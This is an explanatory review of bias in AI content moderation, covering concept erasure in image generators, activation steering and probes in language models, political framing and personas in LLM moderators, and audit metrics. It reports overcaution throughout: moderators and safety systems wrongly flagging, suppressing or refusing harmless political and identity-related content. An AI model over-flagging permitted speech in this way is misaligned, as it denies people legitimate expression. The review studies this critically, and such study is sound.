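Learned prompts for CLIP can be hard to interpret even when nobody tries to make them misleading. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) introduced CoOp, a method that learns a prompt to improve CLIP's accuracy on a set of images. For photographs of pets, the nearest words to the learned prompt included "fluffy" and "paw", but also "harlan" and "asteroid". Kamiya and colleagues examined CoOp's prompts with a method that describes each embedding as a weighted mix of 10,000 common words. Across 11 sets of images, an average of only 1.6 of the ten most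 heavily weighted words stayed in the top ten after training. For satellite pictures of cropland, "farmland" and "crops" dropped below the hundredth place and "baseman" rose into the top ten, while accuracy on that set of images improved by 60 percentage points.

Some of these changes may come from the method of description, because similar words can replace one another. Kamiya and colleagues needed about 450 words to reproduce an embedding closely, so a list of four words leaves out most of what a prototype contains.

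The words still carry some information. "Riots", "policeman" and "slaughter" relate to violence, and a random method would be unlikely to pick them from a vocabulary of 49,000 tokens. "Protester" appears in three of the 12 violence prototypes with published words. Some prototypes therefore probably represent protest-like scenes, but the lists are a poor guide to how strongly they do so or whether a peaceful march would match.

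### Where the link to protest could come from

Cai and colleagues count riots as a form of violence. If their violence prompts describe riots, the generator will draw angry crowds, and "protester" is a sensible word for the people in them. The link between violence and "protester" would then come from the researchers' definition and need not reflect any prejudice in CLIP. Their published code generates the prompts from a file of "concept facets", so anyone can check whether the facets for violence include protests.

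The twin prompts matter as much as the originals. Take the invented embeddings used earlier, which measure crowds first and violence second: (3, 2) for a riot, (4, 1) for a peaceful march and (1, 3) for a fistfight in a kitchen. Suppose the twin of a riot prompt describes a nearly empty square, with the embedding (1, 0). The difference is (2, 2), and

cos(march, difference) = (4·2 + 1·2) / (√17 · √8) = 0.86

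cos(fight, difference) = (1·2 + 3·2) / (√10 · √8) = 0.89

The march matches this prototype almost as well as the fight does. If the twin describes a peaceful march instead, the difference is (3, 2) − (4, 1) = (−1, 1). The fight's similarity to the new prototype is 0.45, and the march's is −0.51. Subtracting the twin removes whatever the two prompts share, so a prototype of violence excludes crowds only if the twins contain crowds too.

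By the same reasoning, "americafirst" and "nigerians" are more troubling than "protester", if they are more than noise. Riots usually involve both protesters and violence, but no definition of shocking content includes being Nigerian, so any link between the two would have to come from the examples in the prompts, Stable Diffusion's images of them, or CLIP.

### What the published scores leave out

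The main test used Q16 to count inappropriate images. Without erasure, Q16 flagged 40.1% of the images that Stable Diffusion generated from prompts in the violence category of a public test set. With prototype erasure, it flagged 5.8%. The share fell from 21.2% to 3.8% for hate and from 42.1% to 10.1% for shocking content.

Q16 and the prototypes are both built on CLIP. If CLIP places crowds with placards near violence, the system will remove such crowds, and Q16 will score an empty street in place of a march as an improvement. The drop in the violence score probably reflects less blood and fewer weapons, but the score cannot distinguish their removal from the removal of harmless scenes that CLIP confuses with them.

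Cai and colleagues measured whether erasure damages images in general by checking how well images still matched their prompts and how far they differed from those of the original model. After they erased Snoopy, the generator could still draw an ordinary dog. But they did not test whether their violence prototypes alter harmless pictures of protests. An average over general prompts would hardly reveal such changes, since few of those prompts mention a protest.

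Studies of other erasure methods suggest that such damage is common. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found that erasing one concept made generators worse at drawing related ones. Erasing koalas, for example, also affected tree kangaroos. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing "red car" affected red buses, and the usual measures failed to detect such side effects. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that methods guided by example images can suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose. Such a method could therefore suppress a peaceful crowd that looks like a riot.

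Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, blame much of the damage on methods that treat a concept's identity and the visual structure it shares with other things as the same signal. They instead give the system a small set of concepts to preserve and adjust the direction of erasure accordingly. They tested this on particular objects, artistic styles and celebrities. Applying it to violence would first require someone to decide that peaceful protest should be among the preserved concepts.

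### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test needs three sets of prompts. The first would describe peaceful protests for causes across the political spectrum, such as a climate march, an anti-abortion vigil, a union picket and a gun-rights rally. The second would describe non-political crowds of similar size and density, such as a street festival or supporters walking to a football match. The third would describe real riots, to confirm that the erasure works.

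The researchers would generate every image twice from the same random starting point, once with the violence prototypes and once without. For each prompt, they would record which prototype, if any, exceeded the threshold τ. People who did not know which version they were seeing would then judge whether the image still showed what the prompt asked for. Human judgments are essential because an automatic measure based on CLIP could repeat the error under investigation. With about 200 prompts in each set, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the prototypes damaged 20% of the protest images and 10% of the images of other crowds.

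If erasure affected protests more than festivals, the system would have an association bias against protest. If it affected both equally, the prototypes would be reacting to crowds, which is still a fault but not a political one. Comparing protests for different causes would show whether erasure affects one side's protests more.

To find the source of the bias, the researchers could rebuild the prototypes from violence prompts that never mention riots, and again from riot prompts paired with descriptions of peaceful marches. If the bias disappeared, the original prompts would be the source. If it persisted, the likely source would be CLIP or the image generator.

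### A harm score for concepts inside a language model

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) monitors a language model while it writes an answer. At each token, it assigns the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally) to the nearest of 800 learned patterns, which the paper calls concepts. If the concept counts as harmful, TRACE shifts the activations towards a similar concept that counts as benign. TRACE calculates a harm score for every concept, so a mistaken association is easier to trace than in the system of Cai and colleagues, who had to interpret their prototypes after training.

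The score depends on how often a concept occurs in answers labelled harmful. For a concept c that appears in N training answers, H of them labelled harmful,

p = (H + a·r) / (N + a)

where r is the share of harmful answers in the whole training set and a = 10. The term with a keeps rare concepts from getting extreme values. The harm score is then

s = (p − r) / (1 − r) if p is at least r, and s = (p − r) / r otherwise

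It runs from −1 to 1, and every concept with a score above zero counts as harmful.

A third of the answers in one of the training sets were harmful. Suppose that one concept represents ordinary descriptions of election campaigns, and that it appears in 60 answers. In 33 of them the model explained how campaigns work. In the other 27 a user had asked for fake news about a candidate, and the model wrote some background on the campaign before the fake story. Then

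p = (27 + 10/3) / (60 + 10) = 0.43

s = (0.43 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.15

TRACE would treat the concept as harmful, although the descriptions themselves were harmless in all 60 answers and most of those answers were safe.

The smoothing does not prevent this. It brings scores closer to zero but never changes their sign, because p exceeds r exactly when H/N exceeds r. A concept that appears in a single answer gets a score of 0.09 if that answer was harmful. The formula also penalises the same words as the early toxicity classifiers. It gives the word "gay" a score of 0.53 in the Wikipedia comments discussed earlier.

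TRACE has an advantage over a word count because its concepts depend on context, so one concept might represent neutral descriptions of a campaign and another might represent lies about it. Part of its training works against this by encouraging tokens from harmful and safe answers to use different concepts. Because the labels apply to whole answers, a harmless sentence in a harmful answer counts as evidence that its concept is harmful.

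TRACE also makes smaller edits where the score is lower. If the highest score of any concept were 0.9, a score of 0.15 would lead to a sixth of the maximum edit. But in a test with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, TRACE still changed the activations at least once in 1,081 of 1,441 safe answers, and at about 11% of the tokens in an average safe answer. The share of refusals among these answers rose only from 24.8% to 25.4%. This suggests that TRACE causes few extra refusals, but the researchers detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss an answer about an election that became vaguer or changed the subject.

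The researchers also had another language model describe the concepts and label each as harmful, benign or neutral. Of the 392 concepts with consistent labels, it labelled 32 harmful, 126 benign and 234 neutral. Checking which neutral concepts have positive scores in TRACE would quickly identify harmless subjects that the system penalises.

### Probes that learn surface cues

TRACE also includes a detector that estimates whether an answer is harmful. Its false alarms often involved instructional, educational or fictional framing, which is common in harmful answers too. Researchers have found similar errors in probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's activations. Probes are popular for detecting harmful requests because they take little compute to run and the activations should reflect what a request means as well as how it is worded.

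Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes use that meaning. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on requests like those in the training data, but classifiers that only counted words and phrases did nearly as well. The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request and kept its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8–37% of these new requests as harmless. When the researchers also rephrased them, the figure rose to 83–100%, so the probes had evidently learned to treat certain phrasings as a sign of harm. The probes also flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set with questions such as how to "kill" a computer process.

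Better training data reduce the problem but do not remove it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. The probes clearly outperformed classifiers that saw only the text. On prompts from other sources, this advantage shrank for some models, and the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

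*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) offers the closest parallel to a peaceful march and a riot. Schwarz compiled pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as spreading malware and analysing it after an attack. In the main set of 70 pairs, probes for five models caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69–99% of the legitimate ones.

These probes had learned something about harm as well as topic, since the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83–93% of the pairs. But scores differed so much between topics that no single threshold worked for all topics. A legitimate question on a sensitive topic could easily score higher than a harmful request on a milder one. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using the pairs themselves, the average of the two error rates was 23–33%.

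*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It found a stable direction in the activations of 12 models that separated harmful from benign prompts, and 100 examples of each were enough to find it. But according to the paper, this direction need not correspond to a single feature of the model, so topic and phrasing could still contribute to it.

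Schwarz's last test suggests that the training examples are the main problem. After training on labelled pairs, probes could distinguish harmful from legitimate requests in all three models tested, so the activations contained the necessary information. The original probes were trained on harmful requests and everyday instructions, which differ in topic as well as in harm. Pairs on political subjects, such as a request for help publicising a lawful march and one for help intimidating the people on it, would test a probe for association bias in the same way.

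## How language models used as moderators react to political topics

A general language model can moderate with only a prompt, without labelled examples or a trained final layer. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* asked models whether a comment was toxic and told them to answer "Yes" or "No". In a second version, the models rated each comment from 1 (non-toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). The prompt in *Covert Bias* (2024) allowed only the answers "hate" and "neutral", and a variant told the model to answer as a particular persona.

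### From a prompt to a verdict

A language model gives every possible next word a number, and higher numbers mean more probable words. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, read these numbers directly and ignored all words except the permitted answers. With two answers, the harm score is

P(yes) = σ(l_yes − l_no)

where l_yes and l_no are the numbers for the two words and σ is the squeezing function used by ordinary classifiers. Nobody has fitted this score to labelled comments, so the meaning of "toxic" comes from whatever the model learned earlier.

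A language model can pick up political bias in both main stages of its training. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, mostly from the web. If the web often mentions a party or a politician in hostile exchanges, the model can learn to associate the name with hostility, much as CLIP does with images and captions. In later training, developers reward answers they prefer and teach the model to refuse harmful requests. If most of the election-related requests in this training ask for disinformation and few are harmless, the model could learn to treat elections in general as a sign of harm, for the same reason that early classifiers learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity.

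*xList-Hate* (2026) attributes the biases of language models to their training data and to the aims of their safety training. There is less evidence for the effect of each one separately. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) examined whether the exaggerated caution of safety-trained chatbots carries over into detecting hate speech, and reported that models of that time were excessively sensitive. This is consistent with the view that safety training contributes to the bias, but a clean test would compare the same model before and after safety training. A test of this kind exists for pretraining.

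### Pretraining on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, started with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that was then a common basis for classifiers. They continued pretraining separate copies on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums, after using a hate speech classifier to remove potentially hateful text from all four collections. They then trained each copy on the same labelled hate speech data with the same settings, so only the partisan text differed.

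The overall F1 scores were close. The two left-leaning versions scored 81.4 and 81.8, the two right-leaning ones 80.7 and 80.2, and the original RoBERTa 81.2. The table shows the versions' scores, from 0 to 100, on hate speech against particular groups.

| Group targeted | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
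| Latinos | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning models at detecting it against dominant groups such as men and white people. Their results support the claim about minorities fairly well, since both left-leaning models beat both right-leaning ones for six of the ten groups tested. The evidence for dominant groups is weaker. Both right-leaning models came out ahead only for white people, and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit data did worst of all for men.

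Most of these gaps are one or two points. Overall F1 scores varied by a few tenths of a point across repeated training runs. Scores for single groups are based on fewer examples and are reported without a similar range. These group scores also combine missed hate with false alarms, so a lower score does not necessarily mean over-moderation.

The experiment shows that training on political text can change a classifier's errors even when the hateful parts are removed. Both right-leaning versions passed a post complaining about "race mixing with asians", which the left-leaning ones flagged. They also flagged a joke about priests abusing children that the left-leaning versions passed. But RoBERTa is tiny by today's standards, and Feng and colleagues trained it on tens of thousands of labelled posts before testing it. A prompted model doesn't get this training on labelled examples, which might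 correct some of what it absorbed from the web.

### False alarms without offensive words

GPT-4o flags harmless comments far more often when they contain offensive words. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* tested the model on 77,788 comments that human annotators had not labelled as toxic, offensive or hateful. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the comments by whether they contained an insult, a slur or profanity. With a yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o flagged 50% of the comments that contained such a term and 6.6% of those that didn't.

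But most of the comments had no offensive term, so even their lower rate produced many errors. The paper reports that roughly half of the false positives had no offensive term. Based on its counts, the share is 42% for the yes-or-no prompt. With ratings, it is 54% if a 3 or higher counts as toxic and 24% if only a 4 or 5 does.

Some of these errors may arise because one of the three datasets was labelled for hate speech, while the prompt asked about toxicity, which is broader. An insult correctly flagged as toxic could therefore count as an error. This problem should be smaller in Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites that annotators labelled for toxicity. There, 70% of GPT-4o's false positives under the yes-or-no prompt contained no offensive term.

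### Asking the model who is speaking

The researchers suspected that models fill in missing context. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, flagged the comment "Yes you are," which is hostile only in certain conversations. When asked why they flagged such comments, the models gave generic answers about insults and belittling, so the researchers designed an indirect test called topic association analysis.

For each of three models, the researchers first collected between 1,210 and 5,000 short comments that the model had wrongly flagged and that contained no offensive terms. They then asked the same model who had most likely written each comment, and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described a participant in a heated online debate. Software grouped the recurring themes in these descriptions into 17 topics, such as politics, sport and the workplace, and the researchers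 added eight more on race, gender and the two main US parties.

The next step measures how much of a topic the scene adds to the comment. If E gives the embedding of a text, t is a list of words describing the topic, c the comment and s the scene, the gap is

g = cos(E(t), E(s)) − cos(E(t), E(c))

A positive gap means the scene is closer to the topic than the comment. The *topic amplification index* I is the share of comments with a positive gap minus the share with a negative one (both taken from a smoothed curve). It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how often a scene is closer to the topic, regardless of how much closer.

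A model might bring politics into every scene, whether or not it had flagged the comment. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure with 5,000 comments that the model had correctly passed and took the difference,

ΔI = I(flagged) − I(passed)

For example, if 70% of the scenes for wrongly flagged comments move towards politics and 30% move away from it, I is 0.4. If the split for passed comments is 55% to 45%, I is 0.1, and the contrast is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

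All three models had strongly positive contrasts for debate, conspiracy and politics. The contrasts for race were mostly close to zero, and those for white people were negative. The scenes for flagged comments also moved towards Republicans more often than towards Democrats. GPT-4 Turbo made the fewest errors but had the strongest contrasts for debate, conspiracy and politics.

That last result is less surprising than it seems, because the 17 topics came from the scenes for flagged comments, which made positive contrasts likely. "Politics" came only from GPT-4 Turbo's scenes. The eight topics that the researchers chose avoid this problem, and among them the contrasts were also higher for the parties than for race or gender. The prompt may also have encouraged political scenes, since one of its three examples described someone watching a politician fall. This should affect flagged and passed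 comments about equally, so the contrast removes much of this effect.

A harder problem is telling whether the scene a model describes led to the flag or followed from it. "Silence would suit you better" is rude, whatever its label. A model may flag it for its tone and then place it in a heated debate because rude remarks are common there. The association with debate would then have played no part in the verdict. The researchers accept that the scenes do not record how a model reached its decision.

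### The prefix experiment

To test whether context changes toxicity ratings, the researchers put different introductions before the same 5,000 harmless comments from Civil Comments and had the models rate every version. The neutral introduction was "In a discussion about something, someone commented:". The others attributed the comment to a politician, a Democrat or a Republican in a discussion about politics, or to a colleague in a discussion about the workplace.

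With the neutral introduction, GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 0.60% of the comments, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.98% and Llama-3.1 8B 5.56%. The table shows the change from these rates, in percentage points, for each of the other introductions, with standard errors.

| Introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, a politician | +0.26 ± 0.07 | +0.90 ± 0.16 | +0.60 ± 0.27 |
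| Workplace, a colleague | +0.14 ± 0.08 | +0.36 ± 0.13 | −0.54 ± 0.22 |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.00 ± 0.06 | +0.38 ± 0.14 | +0.18 ± 0.28 |
| Politics, a Republican | +0.16 ± 0.07 | +1.16 ± 0.17 | +1.06 ± 0.30 |

A change of twice its standard error normally counts as statistically significant. But with twelve comparisons, one or two could reach that level by chance, so a stricter threshold of about 2.9 standard errors is safer. Four changes pass it: "politics" in the two GPT models, and "Republican" in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama. Llama's rise for "politics" and fall for "workplace" are suggestive at best.

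GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 107 comments when a Republican was speaking and 68 when a Democrat was, which is a clear difference. Llama flagged 331 and 287, so a real difference is likely. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 38 and 30, which is too small a gap to tell whether there is a real difference.

The effects are small in absolute terms. GPT-4 Turbo's increase of 0.26 percentage points amounts to 13 comments out of 5,000. Relative to the neutral rate, though, that is an increase of about 40%, and the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly doubled. A platform that checked a million harmless political comments with GPT-4 Turbo would remove about 2,600 more of them, if its comments resembled these and a real political setting had the same effect as the introduction.

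Whether the topic causes the effect is less certain, because the introductions change both the topic and the speaker. The introduction that names a Democrat also mentions a discussion about politics, yet GPT-4 Turbo flagged exactly as many comments with it as with the neutral introduction. Mentioning politics evidently wasn't enough to change the number flagged, and the speaker seems to matter. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found more generally that naming a speaker's identity can change whether a model labels a comment hate speech. This happened more often for some ethnicities than others, and less often with larger models. Testing a politician and a colleague with each topic, politics and the workplace, would separate the effects of speaker and topic.

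Some of the extra flags may be justified. The annotators judged the comments without these introductions, and "they should all go home" is harsher from a politician discussing immigration than from a colleague discussing a long meeting. This objection applies less to the comparison between parties, where only the speaker's party changes. A moderator could still reasonably read some comments differently depending on who makes them, but it is hard to see why this should so often count against Republicans.

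The three models date from 2023 and 2024. Among the eleven models that *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* compared, larger ones generally produced fewer false positives than smaller ones from the same developer. Newer models may therefore make fewer errors too, but the result for GPT-4 Turbo suggests that the remaining errors may be uneven across topics.

### Disagreement between models

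A platform's choice of model can matter more than any of these introductions. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates and scored them with seven systems. These were four general language models, Perspective, and the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Most of the sentences were hateful ones that began "All [group] are" or "Some [group] are", continued with a hateful phrase, and nearly always ended with one encouraging hostility or harm. The 125 groups included 17 defined by ideology.

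Mistral's moderation service gave hateful sentences about "woke people" an average score of 0.94. For the same sentences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.54, GPT-4o 0.46 and OpenAI's moderation service 0.42. Mistral's service also averaged 0.94 over all groups, so it scored hate against "woke people" as severely as it scored hate in general. OpenAI's moderation service averaged at least 0.58 over all groups, so its score for "woke people" was at least 0.16 below its overall average. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how severely to score hate in general, and a smaller part is about this group.

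Across all seven systems, hateful sentences about ideological groups received an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for racial groups and 0.82 for groups defined by sexual orientation. This gap could be deliberate, since many hate speech policies protect race and religion but not political opinion. A system that follows such a policy should score "All liberals are vermin" lower than the same sentence about an ethnic group.

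Positive sentences are a better test of over-moderation. Most systems gave those without slurs average scores below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's service averaged around 0.1. Scores differed most for positive sentences about "alt-right members", which Mistral's service scored at 0.957 and GPT-4o at 0.000. Fasching and Lelkes infer that Mistral's service treats the group's name itself as a sign of hate. But praise for an extremist movement isn't clearly harmless, and some platforms forbid it. Sentences about "conservatives" and "liberals" would be a fairer test of political bias, because the alt-right is so closely tied to white nationalism.

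The general models were also less consistent than the dedicated services in turning scores into decisions. Mistral's moderation service flagged everything above 0.63 and OpenAI's everything above roughly 0.40, whatever the group. Fasching and Lelkes asked the general models for both a score and a verdict. Mistral Large, a general model, switched to "hate" at about 0.4 for "woke people" and Christians but at about 0.5 for Asians, so two sentences with the same score could get different verdicts.

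None of this shows which system is right. Fasching and Lelkes were extending the study by comparing the scores with human judgments, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where they work.

### Models given a political role

An operator can also change a moderator's politics through the prompt, which takes far less compute than pretraining on partisan text. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models answer the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented personas. The test places respondents on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. For each model, they kept 400 of the most extreme personas and had the model moderate posts as each one.

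Giving the text models a persona hardly changed their overall accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was 78.0% without a persona and 78.3% with one. But it labelled 36.7% of posts as hateful in libertarian-left roles and 31.5% in authoritarian-right ones. The differences were larger for 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups and that annotators had labelled hateful. The table shows the percentage of these posts that two of the models caught.

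| Group attacked | Llama-3.1-70B, left persona | Llama-3.1-70B, right persona | Qwen2.5-32B, left persona | Qwen2.5-32B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 37.3 |
| Democrats | 64.9 | 49.0 | 49.8 | 44.4 |
| Conservatives | 53.9 | 61.6 | 43.4 | 50.9 |
| Republicans | 55.5 | 68.0 | 45.1 | 51.4 |

Both larger models caught more attacks on the persona's own side. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B didn't show this pattern and flagged more content in left-wing roles, whichever side was under attack. Civelli and colleagues suggest that larger models take on a political role more fully, but this conclusion is tentative because it is based on three text models from two families.

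Every post in this test was hateful, so the figures measure missed hate and don't show how the personas affect moderation of harmless political posts. They also come from a model told to play extreme roles, so they are poor evidence of how it moderates by default. They do show that an operator could bias a moderator towards one party without noticeably lowering its score on a standard accuracy test.

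Debevc and colleagues found weaker effects in September 2026. They tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, with and without political personas, while varying the wording and format of the prompt. The personas strongly shifted the models' answers to the questionnaire. On its economic scale, which runs from −10 to +10, one Gemma model moved from −2.7 to +6.9 as a free-marketeer and −7.4 as a Marxist. In hate speech detection, the personas only modestly changed the average probability of "hate", and in most of the models the phrasing of the instruction had a similar effect.

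The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Debevc and colleagues averaged scores over posts about ten identity groups, none of them political. If a left-wing persona raises the scores for attacks on one group and lowers them for attacks on another, the average barely changes. The pattern that Civelli and colleagues found could therefore exist in these models without appearing in the average.

Without any persona, the results varied considerably with the group under attack. The largest Gemma model caught 96% of the hateful posts about LGBTQ+ people, but only 59% of the posts it flagged were hateful. If half of the test posts for each group were hateful, as in the test set overall, it wrongly flagged about two thirds of the non-hateful posts about LGBTQ+ people. For Christians, it caught 60% of the hateful posts and, under the same assumption, wrongly flagged about a quarter of the non-hateful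 ones.

A model's score on a political questionnaire is a poor substitute for testing its moderation. Debevc and colleagues found that the larger models leaned left and libertarian, as earlier studies had found, but the results changed with the language, the wording and the order of the answers. A model that always picked the first option would score as clearly authoritarian. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre because its answers were no more consistent than chance. Debevc and colleagues have not yet reported whether a model's political score predicts which groups' posts it misjudges.

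## How the bias is measured and what audits have found

Auditors test moderation directly in three main ways. They fill sentence templates with different identity terms, swap one name or group for another in existing text, or compare the scores of real comments that mention a group with those of comments that don't.

### Sentence templates

Several audits reuse the templates of Dixon and colleagues, who combined 50 identity terms with short phrases to make about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic and half harmless, such as "Being gay is great." Every term appears in the same phrases, so any difference between a classifier's scores for "gay" and "straight" sentences must come from the words themselves.

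*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) points out that such simple sentences mainly reveal large errors tied to particular words. A fixed list of terms also misses comments that discuss a group without naming it, such as those about "same-sex marriage".

Developers can also train a model to pass the test. OpenAI trained its moderation model on sentences built this way, according to *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025). On the templates, the model's false positive rate for sentences about non-Christian religions was a tenth of its overall rate. On a larger collection of mostly real comments, its rate for text about these religions was 2.2 times its overall rate. The training did not fully work even on the templates, where the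 false positive rate for LGBT terms was 3.6 times the overall rate.

### Swapping names in real comments

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, used real comments instead of templates. They drew 1,000 comments from each of four collections: replies to politicians on Facebook, replies to other public figures on Facebook, Reddit, and the forums of the fitness site Fitocracy. Every comment contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she". The researchers replaced it with the names of controversial public figures, chosen by how often their Wikipedia pages were edited, and scored each version with a toxicity model.

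If f(x) is the score of a comment x, and f(x_n) its score after the name n replaces the pronoun, the effect of the name is the average of

f(x_n) − f(x)

over all the comments. On Reddit, some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Politicians and actors tended to get higher scores than musicians and athletes. Prabhakaran and colleagues hid the names in these results, so nobody can check whether one party's politicians fared worse than the other's.

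The average understates how much changing the name can change a single comment's score. Across the four collections, the highest and lowest scores for the same comment with different names were 0.10 to 0.12 apart on average. The gap can be larger in short sentences. For example, "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69.

To find out how often such gaps change a decision, the researchers took the set A of comments that the model labelled toxic in their original form and the set B that it labelled toxic with a given name, and calculated the Jaccard distance between them,

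1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the model flags 100 comments containing the pronoun, and replacing it with a name moves 15 of them below the threshold and 10 others above it. Then 85 comments are flagged in both versions and 110 in at least one, so the distance is 1 − 85/110, or 0.23. In the study, the average distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret this to mean that roughly 10–40% of toxic labels could be reversed. That is slightly too high, because the distance also counts new flags. In the example, only 15% of the original flags disappear.

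Changing the name in a comment shifted the score more when the comment was mild than when it was toxic (the size of the change correlated at −0.48 with the original score). A comment full of insults scores near the maximum whoever it names, so the bias most affects people who write fairly harmless comments.

A change in score is not always an error. The researchers acknowledge that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different scores. They also deliberately chose controversial people, and ordinary names would probably change scores less.

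Averaging over sentences can also hide differences. A term that raises the scores of harmless sentences and lowers those of toxic ones could have an average effect of zero. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) therefore replaced "person" with other terms in 33 template sentences of varying toxicity, kept all 33 scores for each term, and grouped terms with similar patterns.

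### Comparing scores on real comments

Different customers choose different thresholds, so Borkan and colleagues wanted measures that don't depend on the threshold. They started from the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two kinds perfectly, and an AUC of 0.5 means that the scores order such pairs no better than chance.

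For each group, Borkan and colleagues calculate three more AUCs from different selections of comments. The *subgroup AUC* uses only comments that mention the group. The *BPSN AUC* (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments that don't mention the group with harmless comments that do. A low value means the classifier will probably over-moderate comments that mention the group. The *BNSP AUC* (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments that don't mention the group with toxic comments that do. A low value suggests the classifier will miss toxic comments that mention the group.

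An invented example with 24 comments shows why one AUC is not enough.

| Comments | Scores of harmless comments | Scores of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Don't mention the group | 16 comments, all at 0.30 or below | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |
| Mention the group | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.95 |

The 18 harmless and 6 toxic comments form 108 pairs, and the classifier orders five of them wrongly. The harmless comment scored 0.65 ranks above two toxic ones, and the harmless comment scored 0.75 ranks above three. The overall AUC is still high, at 103/108, or 0.95, and the subgroup AUC and the BNSP AUC are both 1. But the BPSN AUC is only 3/8, or 0.38, because all five errors fall among the eight pairs it compares.

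No threshold in this example works well for everyone. A threshold of 0.45 catches all the toxic comments but also flags both harmless comments about the group. A threshold of 0.78 no longer flags those two but misses three of the four toxic comments that don't mention the group. The overall AUC looks better when mentions of the group are rarer. With 1,600 harmless background comments instead of 16, it would be 0.9995, while the BPSN AUC would still be 0.38.

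The first version of Perspective scored harmless sentences too high when they contained certain identity terms. On template test sentences, "homosexual" had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word scored higher, more often than not, than a toxic sentence with another identity term. By the sixth version, which Jigsaw had retrained to reduce the bias, the BPSN AUC had risen to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

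Borkan and colleagues also released 1.8 million real comments with toxicity labels. For 450,000 of them, paid raters marked which groups each comment mentioned. About 28% of the comments that mentioned gay people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Real differences in toxicity rates like this one do not distort the three AUCs, because each AUC compares toxic comments with harmless ones, regardless of how many there are of each.

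Both versions of Perspective showed more bias on the real comments than on the templates. Black, gay and Jewish people were among the groups with the strongest bias towards toxicity, and men, Christians and Asians were among those with the weakest. The retrained version did better for most groups on comments of under 100 characters, but barely differed from the first on the full set. As with false positive rates, part of this bias could arise because harmless comments about some groups are angrier. But the terms with the strongest bias on the templates referred to the groups with the strongest bias on the real comments, which suggests that the identity terms themselves were at least part of the cause.

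A classifier can have a BPSN AUC near 1 for a group and still treat that group unequally. In the sixth version, sentences with "bisexual" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99. But another of the paper's measures, which compares harmless sentences only with each other, implies that a harmless sentence with "bisexual" scored higher than one without it about 91% of the time. A customer who set a low threshold would therefore see harmless sentences with "bisexual" flagged more often than others.

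### Five commercial services

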